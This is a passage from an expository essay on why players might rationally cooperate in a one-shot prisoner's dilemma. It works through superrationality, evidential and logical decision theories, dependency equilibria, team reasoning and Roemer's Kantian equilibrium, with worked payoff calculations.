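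Suppose there is a single rational answer and both players will find it, but Row hasn't found it yet. If the answer is to defect, Column will defect, and Row would get 0 by mistakenly cooperating instead of 1 by defecting. If the answer is to cooperate, Column will cooperate, and Row would get 5 by mistakenly defecting instead of 3 by cooperating. Row does better by defecting in both cases, and in the second it is hard to see why defecting would be a mistake at all. From the premise that rational players choose alike, Row can infer what Column will do if both are rational, but not that Column would also depart from the rational answer if Row did.

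Binmore calls the argument from symmetry the "fallacy of the twins". Twins who had to act alike would have only two possible outcomes, and they should choose the one that gives each of them 3. But Row and Column choose separately, and nothing forces their choices to match. According to van Basshuysen (2017), in *Book review*, Bermúdez finds the same fallacy here as in Lewis's comparison with Newcomb's problem, and thinks the symmetry argument turns the one-shot dilemma into a different game.

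In the arithmetic example, if the schoolgirl writes 49 by mistake, the schoolboy still writes 39. Before doing the sum, she can truly say "if the answer turns out to be 49, he will write 49 too", but that doesn't give her any control over what he writes. Nor can she argue that the answer is 49 because she would prefer that they both write 49. Hofstadter's player does something close to this in the sixth and seventh steps, where she settles what reason recommends by asking which recommendation she would prefer everyone to receive.

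A superrationalist has a good reply to this last point. Unlike the answer to a division problem, the answer to "what should I do?" surely depends on what happens to the people who give it. If all rational players must receive the same advice, then what would happen if they all followed it is relevant to what the advice should be. Taking this into account need not be wishful thinking, because the question is a practical one.

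Hofstadter also answers the objection that Row could count on Column to cooperate and then defect. He imagines two friends with identical tastes in music who both prefer the first of two concerts on the same night. Jane's friend wishes she would go to the second and report on it, because the two of them hear music the same way. But for the same reason, Jane will go to the first. In the dilemma, Row expects Column to cooperate only because Column reasons as Row does. If Row's reasoning ends in defection, so does Column's, and Row has no cooperator to exploit.

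That reply works against a player who hopes to outwit a perfect match, but it doesn't help a player choose between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Row can conclude "we will both defect" without inconsistency, and Hofstadter admits that the reasoning confirms itself whichever choice the player reaches, calling it "a benign circle of logic". Critics will say the circle is benign only for defection, because a player who expects the other to defect has no reason to change, while a player who expects the other to cooperate could gain 2 points by defecting. The superrationalist must deny that Row could collect those 2 points, which brings the argument back to what Column would do if Row chose differently.

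Bermúdez's charge that the argument changes the game is less damaging than it looks. Hofstadter does not change the payoff table, and either player remains physically able to defect. Orthodox game theorists also use assumptions about the players to rule out three of the four outcomes, and nobody accuses them of replacing the dilemma with a game that has only one outcome. However, they compare all four outcomes before concluding that both players will defect, while a superrationalist removes two before making any comparison. The superrationalist needs to justify removing those outcomes first, and a premise about symmetry doesn't do that.

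According to van Basshuysen, the economist Giacomo Bonanno makes the missing premise explicit by arguing that cooperating can be rational for a player who believes that the other will cooperate if she does. But her choice has no effect on the other player's, so this belief needs some other justification. Two perfectly rational followers of causal decision theory satisfy the first five steps. They face the same problem, know each other to be rational and will certainly choose alike, yet both defect. To get from symmetry to cooperation, a player also needs a decision rule that counts the other's matching choice in favor of her own. Hofstadter shows what such a rule would recommend, but not that every rational person must accept one.

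As a proposed resolution of the dilemma, superrationality leaves the payoffs unchanged and appeals only to each player's own winnings. Hofstadter asks his readers to imagine players who set guilt and morality aside, which separates his rule from a Kantian one. But the rule gives a player a reason to cooperate only if she already accepts that her choice and her partner's will match.

### When one player is slightly different

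Even if the superrational argument works for players who are exactly alike, real players never are, and some differences between them affect the argument much more than others.

A small difference between the players' payoffs doesn't necessarily rule out mutual cooperation. If Column would get 5.1 for defecting alone while Row would get 5, the game is no longer strictly symmetric and Hofstadter's method doesn't apply. Fourny's method still yields mutual cooperation, because the order of the payoffs hasn't changed.

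A small difference in reasoning can defeat the argument from symmetry. Suppose Column reasons exactly as Row does until both conclude that they will cooperate, but Column then notices that defecting would earn 2 extra points, and defects. Column gets 5 and Row gets 0. General similarity, in education or intelligence for instance, is therefore not enough, because the players must also agree at the last step. When Hofstadter tried the game on twenty friends he considered very bright, they didn't all choose alike.

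Howard found the same fragility in a model that replaces people with computer programs. Each program receives the other's code before it moves, and cooperates only if the code is identical to its own. Adding a few blank spaces to a line of the code therefore produces a new type of program, which cooperates with its own copies but defects against the originals. As a partial remedy, Howard suggests comparing only the part of the code that handles the prisoner's dilemma, so that two programs could cooperate even if the rest of their code differed. He still regards it as a real problem to cooperate with a wider range of partners without becoming easy to exploit.

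People can't read one another's code, so they have to act without being sure what others will do. Hofstadter worried that a tiny doubt could grow until it destroyed cooperation, and he illustrated this with a game proposed by his friend Bob Wolf, a mathematician. Twenty people sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000. If anyone pushes, those who pushed get $100 each and the rest get nothing. Not pushing seems the obvious choice, until a player considers that someone else might waver. She notices that this thought has made her waver slightly too, and infers that everyone else is wavering. It now seems likely that someone will push, so she pushes. Hofstadter called this "reverberant doubt" and thought that clever people would be especially prone to it.

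This game is a stag hunt, since nobody gains by pushing if all the others hold back. Holding back also remains the better choice under more doubt than Hofstadter's story suggests. If each of the other nineteen has an independent chance *e* of pushing, holding back is worth $1,000 × (1 − *e*)¹⁹ on average, which is more than the $100 from pushing as long as *e* is below about 11%.

A similar calculation shows how much doubt superrational cooperation could withstand in the prisoner's dilemma, if one grants that superrational players move together. Suppose a fraction *s* of the population is superrational, the rest always defect, and nobody can tell which is which. If the superrational players all cooperate with probability *p*, each of them averages:

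V(*p*) = 1 + (4*s* − 1)*p* − *sp*²

With the standard payoffs, the best shared strategy for superrational players is to always cooperate when at least half the population is superrational. Between a quarter and a half, they do best by cooperating some of the time. If 40% are superrational, for example, each should cooperate with a probability of 75%. At a quarter or below, they should always defect. On this calculation, a superrational player should cooperate even if her partner is only 50% likely to think as she does.

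But the ordinary defectors still do better. When nine people in ten are superrational, cooperators average 2.7 and defectors average 4.6, as in section 1. A causal decision theorist in this population compares those two numbers, while a superrational player compares 2.7 with 1, which is what she would get if every other superrational player defected along with her.

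## Cooperating because the other's choice is correlated with yours

Hofstadter's players have to be sure that they will choose alike, but evidential decision theory requires much less. It tells a player to choose the act that would be the best news, counting what the act indicates about other people's choices as well as what it causes. If Tanya learned that she had stayed silent, she would have some reason to think that Cinque, who resembles her, had stayed silent too. The theory tells her to stay silent if his choice is likely enough to match hers, even if she doubts that he is her double or that rational people always agree. The payoffs determine how likely a match has to be.

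### How likely a match has to be

Let *p* be the probability that Cinque's choice matches Tanya's, whichever choice she makes. If she cooperates, she gets R when they match and S when they don't. If she defects, she gets P when they match and T when they don't. Her expected payoffs are:

- Cooperate: *p*R + (1 − *p*)S
- Defect: *p*P + (1 − *p*)T

Cooperating is better when *p*(R − P) is greater than (1 − *p*)(T − S). Solving for *p* gives:

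*p* > (T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P))

With the standard payoffs, T − S is 5 and R − P is 2, so Tanya should cooperate if *p* is above 5/7, or about 0.71. If *p* is 0.8, her expected payoff is 2.4 from cooperating and 1.8 from defecting. If *p* is 0.6, it is 1.8 from cooperating and 2.6 from defecting.

The threshold is always above one half, because T − S is always larger than R − P, but how far above depends on the payoffs. Lewis's version with a thousand and a million dollars gives 0.5005, as in section 2. The forum essay *A Case for Cooperation* uses prison terms of zero, one, two and three years, which give 0.75.

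The formula holds only if *p* is the same whichever choice Tanya makes. Suppose nine people in ten cooperate for reasons unconnected with her. If she cooperates, she will match her partner 90% of the time, well above 5/7. But her partner would be just as likely to cooperate if she defected, so defecting would still be the better choice, as in section 1. In general, let *a* be the probability that Cinque cooperates given that Tanya does, and *b* the probability that he cooperates given that she defects. With the standard payoffs, she should cooperate only if 3*a* is greater than 1 + 4*b*, which requires *b* to be a good deal lower than *a*.

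In larger groups, a weaker correlation can be enough. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* describes a game in which twenty people each answer a letter with C or D. Answering C gives each of the other nineteen $2, and answering D gives the sender $5. Everyone gets $38 if all cooperate and $5 if all defect, yet D dominates. On the evidential view, a participant should answer C if doing so raises the number of other cooperators she expects by more than 2.5. For that, each of the other nineteen needs to be, on average, only about 13 percentage points more likely to cooperate if she does.

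Oesterheld thinks that participants who know they reason alike should cooperate. But he concedes that the argument has few implications for people dealing with each other on Earth, because they usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide. If Tanya has known Cinque for years and is 95% sure that he will confess, her own decision should barely change that estimate.

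### Whether the belief can be rational

Someone who accepts this arithmetic can still object to the belief behind it, since Tanya's choice has no effect on Cinque's.

Bonanno, in *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, asks whether believing "if I cooperate, so will she, and if I defect, so will she" violates any principle of rationality. He starts from the usual definition, that a choice is rational if it is the best one given the person's preferences and beliefs. By this definition, followers of the radio preacher Harold Camping acted rationally when they sold their homes to publicize his prediction that the Rapture would come on May 21, 2011. Anyone who calls them irrational has to find fault with their beliefs. Likewise, a critic of the player who cooperates has to explain what is wrong with that player's belief.

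Critics usually object that a player who considers a different act must keep her beliefs about the other players' choices unchanged, because simultaneous choices can't influence each other. Much of game theory assumes this condition without stating it. Bonanno replies that game theorists already accept correlated beliefs about *other* people. In an example he takes from Robert Aumann, player 3 knows that players 1 and 2 went to the same business school but doesn't know what the school teaches. Player 3 can reasonably expect them to act alike without thinking that either influences the other. Bonanno concludes that the same belief, held by player 1 about herself and player 2, may be farfetched but is "not necessarily irrational".

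This comparison defends the belief that the two choices are correlated, but not evidential decision theory's use of that belief. A causal decision theorist can agree with player 3 about the correlation. The dispute is over whether player 1 should let it guide her choice, and player 3 never has to decide that because he isn't choosing between the two acts.

The dispute is harder to see because "if" is used in two kinds of sentence. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did" is true, since somebody shot him, but "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have" is probably false. In the same way, Tanya can believe that if she confesses, Cinque will turn out to have confessed, while denying that if she were to confess, he would confess as a result. Bonanno agrees with the philosopher Keith DeRose that people deciding what to do normally say "if I do", not "if I were to do".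 This supports the evidential view only weakly, because in nearly all everyday decisions both kinds of sentence lead to the same choice.

*A Case for Cooperation* reports another complaint, from an economist, that a player who reasons this way believes the choices will match because she wants them to. That criticism is fair if she picked *p* to suit her hopes, but not if she set it at 0.8 because eight in ten similar pairs have chosen alike. The essay relies on looser evidence, arguing that nearly everything is correlated and that two people with similar upbringings, information and payoffs will therefore tend to choose alike. That may well put *p* above one half, but it doesn't show that *p* is above 5/7.

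### Dependency equilibria

Nash's definition of equilibrium treats the players' choices as both causally and probabilistically independent, the two senses distinguished in section 2. In *Dependency Equilibria*, the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn (2007) proposed an alternative to show how one-shot cooperation could be rational. *Dependency Equilibria: Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems*, a fuller treatment by Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, keeps the assumption of causal independence but drops that of probabilistic independence.

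A dependency equilibrium assigns a probability to each pair of choices so that every act a player might perform has the highest expected payoff available to that player, with each act's payoff calculated conditional on performing it. Suppose that in the standard dilemma both players cooperate with probability 5/14, both defect with probability 5/14, and each is the only cooperator with probability 2/14. A player who cooperates then has a 5/7 chance of meeting a cooperator, and a player who defects has a 2/7 chance. Both acts have an expected payoff of 15/7, so this is an equilibrium. Each player averages about 2.14, more than twice the payoff from mutual defection.

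Certain mutual cooperation is also a dependency equilibrium, but the proof requires a limit. If both players are certain to cooperate, the probability that a player defects is zero, so her expected payoff given that she defects is undefined under the usual formula for conditional probability. Suppose instead that the probability that both cooperate is 1 − ε and the probability that both defect is ε. A player then gets 3 given that she cooperates and 1 given that she defects. This is true however small ε is, so cooperating is still best in the limit.

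In a passage Bonanno quotes, Spohn says the players believe that something earlier may have caused both their actions. They don't have to believe that their actions cause each other.

The main weakness of Spohn's dependency equilibrium is that too many outcomes qualify. *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) proves that a prisoner's dilemma has infinitely many dependency equilibria that are better for both players than mutual defection. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) proves, for a broader class of games, that any outcome is a dependency equilibrium if it improves on an ordinary equilibrium for someone and makes nobody worse off. Mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium. Cooperation is therefore consistent with some beliefs about correlation, but Tanya can't use the concept to decide which beliefs to hold.

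*Geometry of Dependency Equilibria* (2022) notes Spohn's admission that he "cannot offer a well developed theory" of these equilibria. Mathematicians have since studied them, and *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) develops a way to narrow them down using a graph that specifies which players' choices may depend on each other. This could help in games with many players, but with only two, the graph either connects them or doesn't, so the only options are Spohn's definition and Nash's.

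### Choosing the output of a shared procedure

Evidential decision theory supports cooperating with a near-copy, but at first sight it also supports giving up harmless licorice because a taste for it is a sign of future migraines. Logical decision theories try to support cooperating without also supporting giving up licorice. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), an early version from outside academic philosophy, represents the decision-maker as a computation that may run in more than one place. Her decision determines the computation's output everywhere it runs.

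Two pocket calculators of the same model don't affect each other, but if that model gave a different answer to a sum, both screens would show it. Likewise, if Tanya and Cinque reason by the same procedure, she can't suppose that it leads her to cooperate and him to defect.

Suppose Tanya thinks there is a probability *s* that Cinque uses her procedure. If he doesn't, he cooperates with probability *q* whatever she does. Her expected payoffs are:

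- Cooperate: 3*s* + (1 − *s*) × 3*q*
- Defect: *s* + (1 − *s*)(1 + 4*q*)

She should cooperate if *s* is greater than (1 + *q*)/(3 + *q*). This threshold is 1/3 if people unlike her always defect, 1/2 if they always cooperate, and 3/7 if they are evenly split. At the 3/7 threshold, Cinque would match her choice 3/7 of the time because he shares her procedure and another 2/7 of the time by chance. The total is 5/7, which is the evidential threshold. When a shared procedure is the only source of correlation, the logical and evidential calculations are the same.

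They differ when the correlation comes only from a common cause. Suppose Tanya and Cinque reason in unrelated ways, but the police gave them tea from the same pot. Half of all pots contain a tasteless drug. People who drink it stay silent nine times in ten, and people who drink plain tea stay silent one time in ten. Among pairs who share a pot, a prisoner's partner stays silent 82% of the time if the prisoner stays silent, but only 18% of the time if the prisoner confesses.

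With the standard payoffs, silence has an expected value of 2.46 under evidential decision theory and confessing has 1.72, so the theory recommends that Tanya stay silent. A logical decision theorist asks what would be different if Tanya's procedure had a different output. The tea would be the same, and so would Cinque's choice, because he uses another procedure. On this reasoning Tanya should confess, as causal decision theory also recommends. Yudkowsky's theory also gives the causal answer in Solomon's Problem, where an act and a misfortune have a common cause, as in the licorice case.

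When two players share a decision procedure, there is usually a common cause. Two copies of a program may come from the same file, and two people may have learned to reason from the same teacher. For a logical decision theorist, this history matters only if it led the players to reason in the same way, not if it merely gave them similar habits or moods.

### The tickle defense

Suppose the drug makes people unusually calm, and Tanya can tell whether she has taken it. If she feels calm, she knows Cinque drank it too and will stay silent nine times in ten, whatever she does. Silence is then worth 2.7 and confessing 4.6. If she doesn't feel calm, silence is worth 0.3 and confessing 1.4. Under evidential decision theory, she should now confess in either case, although she should have stayed silent when she couldn't tell.

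Philosophers call this reasoning the *tickle defense*, because the common cause produces a feeling, or "tickle", that the person notices before she acts. Once she has taken the feeling into account, her act gives her no further evidence about the cause. Defenders of evidential decision theory use this argument to explain why their theory permits eating licorice. Someone who notices a craving for licorice already has the evidence about migraines, and eating it gives her no more.

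The same argument could undermine the evidential case for cooperating. If Tanya resembles Cinque because of their upbringing and temperament, and she knows how these incline her to act, she may learn very little more about him from her final choice. An evidential decision theorist who uses the tickle defense in the licorice case therefore has to explain why it doesn't also justify confessing.

The best answer is that a near-copy shares Tanya's inclinations and any further deliberation about them. Suppose she notices a strong inclination to cooperate and wonders whether to resist it. Her copy notices the same inclination and wonders the same thing, so if she resists, the copy will too. Knowing her inclination therefore doesn't remove the correlation. The correlation would become useless only when she knew how her deliberation would end, and by then she would have nothing left to decide.

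This answer works for copies but weakens as the resemblance loosens. Two siblings or former classmates may share many background traits that they can observe in themselves, but not the last few steps of their reasoning. Tanya needs to know how often people who have *already noticed* the same inclinations go on to make matching choices. That figure may be much lower than the match rate in the whole population. In the tea example, the overall match rate is 82%, but once the players know what they drank, their choices aren't correlated at all.

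Some philosophers doubt that people can predict their own choices while making them. Bonanno mentions several, including Spohn and Isaac Levi, whose slogan was that "deliberation crowds out prediction". If they are right, Tanya can never know her own mind well enough for her choice to provide no evidence. But she can still know that she feels calm, and the tickle defense requires only this in the tea example.

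The table shows what each theory recommends in the standard dilemma, assuming that any correlation is strong enough to pass its threshold.

| What links the two choices | Causal | Evidential | Logical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| A shared procedure | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Only a common cause, whose effect the player can't detect | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |
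| Only a common cause, whose effect the player can detect | Defect | Defect | Defect |

Self-knowledge is less of a problem for logical decision theories, because they don't treat the act as evidence. Yudkowsky gives an example in *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can’t Solve*, a forum post that came before the 2010 paper. A selfish traveler is dying in the desert, and an equally selfish driver who is very good at reading faces offers him a ride to town for $100 on arrival. Once in town, the traveler is already safe, so paying would neither help him nor be evidence of anything good. A traveler who reasons this way can't honestly promise to pay, so the driver leaves without him. A logical decision theorist would pay, because the ride depended on what the traveler's decision procedure would do in town.

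### What counts as the same procedure

Logical decision theorists have a different problem, which is to specify when two people are using the same procedure. Suppose Tanya works through the payoffs and decides to stay silent, while Cinque stays silent because his grandmother taught him never to help the police. Although their choices match, they clearly aren't using the same procedure, because his choice would have been the same if her calculation had come out differently.

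It is less clear whether Cinque follows the same procedure as Tanya if he considers the payoffs in a different order, or reasons just as she does except when he is tired. If almost any difference makes two procedures distinct, cooperation becomes as fragile as it was between Howard's programs, where a few blank spaces could prevent it. A looser standard could treat any two procedures that give the same answer here as the same, but that would include the grandmother's rule. Logical decision theorists need a standard between these two, because the standard determines *s*, and therefore what Tanya should do.

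Logical decision theorists also need to explain what it means to suppose that a procedure has a different output. If Tanya's procedure in fact returns "cooperate", then supposing that it returns "defect" is like supposing that 2 plus 2 is 5. They have no general account of what else would be true in that case. The answer seems obvious for exact copies, since both outputs would change together, but it isn't obvious for a partner who shares only part of the reasoning.

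Academic philosophers have been slow to accept these theories. One refereed a paper by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on a later version, functional decision theory, and afterward published the review as *On Functional Decision Theory*. The referee recommended major revisions, and the journal rejected the paper. The referee also thinks the theory itself is wrong.

### The loop of mutual conditioning

In the same forum post, Yudkowsky listed a problem with his own theory that he couldn't solve. A selfish player shouldn't cooperate merely because she predicts the other player will, since she would do better by defecting against an unconditional cooperator. She should cooperate only if the other player will cooperate *if and only if* she does. The other player reasons the same way about her. Her choice therefore depends on how his choice depends on hers, which depends on how her choice depends on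 his, and so on without end.

In a symmetric prisoner's dilemma, players who base their decisions on each other's can avoid circular reasoning by assuming that they will reach the same conclusion. Yudkowsky's theory also works in Newcomb's problem, because the problem specifies how the predictor responds to each choice. But Yudkowsky had no general solution for cases where several agents face different options and each wants to base its decision on how the others would respond.

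Later researchers have made progress in two settings. They have shown that a program that can read its opponent's code can sometimes prove what the opponent will do without simulating it forever (section 7). For agents that learn about each other from experience, they have treated the loop as a problem about beliefs.

Suppose agent A has a list of strategies that B might be following, and works out its own best strategy from that list. B does the same with a list for A. If A's best strategy isn't on B's list, B can't predict A correctly. Adding it to B's list changes B's beliefs, which may change B's best strategy to one that isn't on A's list. Adding that strategy to A's list changes A's best strategy in turn. The two agents can predict each other reliably only if their lists already include the strategies that agents with those lists would choose.

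Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) credit earlier researchers with solving this problem for agents that treat themselves as separate from the world they predict. Their paper, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, extends the solution to agents that regard themselves as part of that world. They prove that there is a predictor, the reflective universal inductor, that can consistently predict a world containing agents who use it. The predictor allows for every world that a computer could simulate, so it doesn't depend on symmetry between the agents.

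This is progress on the loop because it shows that agents can predict each other without contradiction or endless regress, but it doesn't settle what they should do when several outcomes are consistent with correct predictions. As with dependency equilibria, the answer depends on the beliefs they start with.

### When self-predicting agents cooperate

Meulemans and colleagues design agents that predict their own actions as well as what they will observe. Each agent considers many possible "universes", each including a description of the agent's own behavior. An agent's action is evidence about which universe it is in, and so about what similar agents are doing. The agents therefore reason as evidential decision theory recommends.

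The paper works through an example in which two identical agents repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Each cares only about the current round, so neither has any reason to build a reputation or fear retaliation. They don't know that they are identical. Each initially assigns probability α to the other being an exact copy and probability 1 − α to the other's strategy being drawn independently from a known range.

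With these payoffs, an agent cooperates when it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy. If α is above one half, both cooperate from the first round. If not, both begin by defecting, and each round of matching choices makes the copy hypothesis more likely, because a copy is certain to match and a stranger might not.

Let *m* be the probability that a randomly drawn strategy would have defected in every round so far. After those rounds of mutual defection, the agents cooperate if:

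α > *m* / (1 + *m*)

Suppose α is 0.2. If *m* is 0.4 after two rounds, the right-hand side is about 0.29, so they defect again in the third. If *m* falls to 0.2 after the third round, the right-hand side is about 0.17, so they cooperate in the fourth. From then on they always cooperate, because each further match is more evidence that they are copies.

*m* may never fall to zero, because some strategies defect forever against a defector. If those strategies have a total probability of 10%, the threshold never drops below 1/11, or about 9%. Agents whose initial belief α is above 1/11 eventually cooperate forever, while those who start at or below it always defect.

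Meulemans and colleagues argue that α should be large, because simpler hypotheses should get higher probabilities and a world with two identical agents takes only about half as long to describe as a world with two different ones. They measure partial similarity by how much shorter a joint description of two agents is than two separate descriptions, which makes the sameness of two procedures a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no question. The argument for a large α is reasonable for agents that know almost nothing about each other, but weak for people, who know from long experience that others often choose differently from them.

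Another example in the paper shows how little an agent's behavior reveals about its reasons. An agent that mistakenly thinks its own move causes the other to copy it has the same threshold for eventual cooperation as an agent that treats its move as evidence of the other's. Both keep matching their partners, so neither sees anything to contradict its belief, and agents that never defect never find out what would have happened if they had. In a more general setting, where agents must also learn what their rewards are, the paper proves that for any fixed pattern of behavior, some set of uncontradicted beliefs can justify it.

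For a single round, the paper shows that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if each agent believes that it will cooperate if and only if the other does, using the same limiting argument as for dependency equilibria. But Tanya and Cinque have no earlier rounds from which to learn whether they are alike, so with the standard payoffs, each would need to start with a probability between one third and one half that the other is a copy, depending on how often they expect strangers to cooperate.

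## Team reasoning and Kantian rules: asking what we should do

Superrational and evidential players each ask "what should I do?", and they cooperate only if they believe the other player's choice is tied to their own. A team reasoner instead asks "what should we do?", looks for the combination of acts that is best for the group, and does her part in it. Of the four combinations open to Tanya and Cinque, mutual silence is best for the pair, so each stays silent without having to treat that silence as evidence of the other's.

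The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed the most detailed versions, and the philosopher Natalie Gold has compared them. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, write the reasoning out as an argument:

1. Each member identifies with the group, which means thinking of it as a single agent with a single goal.
2. Each member wants the group's payoff to be as high as possible.
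3. Exactly one combination of acts achieves this.
4. Everyone in the group knows all of this, knows that the others know it, and so on.
5. Each member should therefore choose their own part of that combination.

In a group of one, team reasoning is ordinary individual reasoning, so Gold and Sugden treat the textbook player's reasoning as a special case of it. They also explain how Tanya can correctly conclude "I should confess" on one occasion and "we should not both confess" on another. The two arguments start from incompatible premises, because she can't treat herself as a separate agent and as part of a larger one in the same argument.

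What a group should do may not settle what each member should do. Bacharach thought that it does, as a matter of logic. In a passage that Gold quotes in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation* (2014), he argues that someone who thinks she and another person should pass each other on the left must also think that she should pass on the left. Gold notes that not everyone accepts this principle. The example is also easy, since neither walker would gain by stepping to the right while the other kept left.

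### Hi-Lo and the difference from altruism

Team reasoning can sound like altruism under another name. Its defenders use a very simple game, Hi-Lo, to show that it isn't.

| | Column chooses high | Column chooses low |
|---|---|---|
| **Row chooses high** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Row chooses low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Nearly everyone chooses high, even when experimenters give the options neutral labels. Yet standard game theory can't explain why they should. Row does better with high if she thinks the chance of Column choosing it is more than one-third, and with low if she thinks it is less. The same is true for Column. Both players choosing high is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both choosing low. Neither player can work out which to expect just from knowing that the other is rational.

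In *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, Gold and Colman (2018) object to the argument that Row, knowing nothing about Column's choice, should treat high and low as equally likely. On that assumption, high is worth 1 to Row on average and low is worth 0.5, so Row should choose high. They reply that Column could follow the same reasoning and would then choose high for certain, which contradicts the assumption.

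Altruism doesn't help Row decide. She and Column always receive the same amount, so however much weight she gives Column's payoff, the weighted average equals the original number and the table doesn't change. A dislike of inequality doesn't change it either, for the same reason. But a team reasoner chooses high, because both players choosing high is the best of the four combinations.

The same gap appears in some prisoner's dilemmas. Gold and Sugden use payoffs of 10, 8, 6 and 0. If each player cares only about the pair's average, mutual cooperation is worth 8, mutual defection 6, and a mismatch 5. Both cooperating and both defecting are now equilibria, so two perfectly benevolent players could still defect. In the standard dilemma, equal concern for both players makes cooperating the better choice whatever the other player does, as in section 1. Gold and Colman are therefore mistaken in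 thinking that such concern turns the standard dilemma into a Hi-Lo game too.

Hi-Lo is good evidence that people sometimes reason as "we", and that a theory without such reasoning is incomplete. It is weaker evidence about the prisoner's dilemma. Gold and Sugden think that team reasoning, once it explains Hi-Lo, extends to the dilemma with only the added assumption that mutual cooperation is best for the pair. But a player who expects her partner to choose high in Hi-Lo also has a selfish reason to choose high, whereas a player who expects cooperation in the dilemma would gain 2 points by defecting.

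### When the other player may not be on the team

In Bacharach's theory, a player identifies with the group only if the concept "we" is part of her *frame*, the set of concepts she uses to think about her situation. He expected Hi-Lo to bring this concept to mind fairly reliably. A prisoner's dilemma does so less reliably, because a player may notice the interest she shares with her partner or may instead think that her partner could double-cross her. Bacharach compared the game to the drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit.

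Let *w* be the probability that any given player thinks as a member of the team, and suppose that everyone else defects. A team reasoner knows *w* but can't tell whether her partner is a team reasoner too. She therefore looks for the plan that would give the pair the highest expected payoff, given that only team reasoners will carry it out. In an example from 1999, Bacharach took the group's payoff to be the average of its members' payoffs. With the standard numbers, that is 3 if both cooperate, 2.5 if one does and 1 if neither does. A plan for both to cooperate is then worth:

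3*w*² + 2.5 × 2*w*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *w*)² = 1 + 3*w* − *w*²

The alternatives are a plan for only one named player to cooperate and a plan for both to defect. The table compares all three plans in the standard dilemma and in another with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and −1.

| Plan for team reasoners | Group's payoff with 5, 3, 1, 0 | Group's payoff with 4, 3, 2, −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 + 3*w* − *w*² | 2 − *w* + 2*w*² |
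| Only one cooperates | 1 + 1.5*w* | 2 − 0.5*w* |
| Both defect | 1 | 2 |

In the standard dilemma, the plan to cooperate is best at any *w* above zero, because even a lone cooperator raises the pair's average from 1 to 2.5. In the other game, a lone cooperator lowers it from 2 to 1.5, so cooperating is worth the risk only if *w* is above one half. Bacharach thought his model could explain why many people cooperate in experiments while many others defect, and why each group finds its own choice obvious.

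Under this model, people who cooperate can end up with less than they would get if everyone defected. Suppose *w* is 0.6 in the second game. Team reasoners cooperate and average 1.4 each, while individualists defect and average 3.2. If everyone had defected, everyone would have received 2. The team's plan raises the average for the whole population to 2.12, but only because the individualists gain more than the team reasoners lose. In the standard dilemma, as Gold and Colman point out, a team reasoner would cooperate even with a partner who was certain to defect, because a total of 5 for the pair is better than 2, even though all 5 would go to her partner.

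Bacharach was willing to accept such sacrifices. According to Gold, he thought group identification could explain why members of nationalist movements are ready to die for their cause.

These results also depend on averaging the players' payoffs, which requires a common scale for comparing one person's gains with another's. In *Beyond rationality*, Colman (2003) holds that team reasoning solves problems of cooperation but calls this aggregation "problematic". The group can rank mutual cooperation above mutual defection without a common scale, since both players prefer it. But this shared preference doesn't settle whether the group should prefer lone cooperation to mutual defection, the comparison that determined whether *w* mattered.

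### Sugden's demand for assurance

Sugden thinks people reason as a team for mutual benefit, so he rejects a version of team reasoning in which they knowingly let others exploit them. In his account in *The logic of team reasoning* (2003), people act as team members only if they have assurance that the others have endorsed the same principle.

This condition looks circular, since each player is waiting for assurance about a rule that requires assurance. Gold and Sugden answer by comparing endorsement of Sugden's rule to ratification of an international treaty that takes effect only when a certain number of states have ratified it. Each state commits itself when it ratifies, but it doesn't have to do anything until enough others have joined.

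This assurance might come from public commitments, or from long experience that others follow a practice, such as giving directions to strangers who ask. Tanya and Cinque may have neither. In that case Sugden's rule doesn't require Tanya to stay silent, while Bacharach's does, given the standard payoffs and a group goal of maximizing the average payoff. People who follow Sugden's rule are therefore much safer among defectors, but they will often defect against strangers who would have cooperated.

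Even a player with assurance can choose not to endorse team reasoning. Sugden doesn't claim that rationality requires it, and an assured player would still get 5 by defecting but only 3 by cooperating.

In *Team reasoning and intentional cooperation for mutual benefit*, Sugden (2014) later replaced the group's payoff with the members' common interests. Gold and Colman explain that he judges a practice against what each player could guarantee alone, which is 1 in the standard dilemma. Mutual cooperation passes this test, and cooperating with a defector fails it. Both players choosing low in Hi-Lo also passes, because each gets 1, which is more than either could guarantee alone. The revised theory protects members from exploitation, but it no longer gives the unique answer to Hi-Lo that made team reasoning attractive.

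### Roemer's Kantian equilibrium

The economist John Roemer tries to explain cooperation without treating the group as an agent. His players keep their own goals, but each asks which strategy she would most like everyone to follow. In a symmetric game, everyone following that strategy is a *Kantian equilibrium*. In the prisoner's dilemma, this gives the same result as Hofstadter's superrationality, including the use of dice when T is above 6. Hofstadter presented the result as what rational players must conclude, while Roemer presents it as how people actually decide when they trust one another and see themselves as being in the same position.

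Roemer's method also covers choices of how much to do. Suppose two fishers share a lake, and each hour of fishing yields 12 fish minus the total hours they both fish. If each fishes for four hours, each catches 16 fish, and neither can do better by changing alone. A Kantian fisher asks how long she would like both of them to fish. She would choose three hours, because each would catch 18 fish if both fished that long.

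When the players differ, they can't all follow the same strategy, so Roemer instead asks whether any player would want everyone to scale their effort up or down by the same factor. If nobody would, the outcome is a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium. Roemer proves that, in games where more effort by one player always helps the others or always harms them, no change from such an equilibrium can make one player better off without making another worse off.

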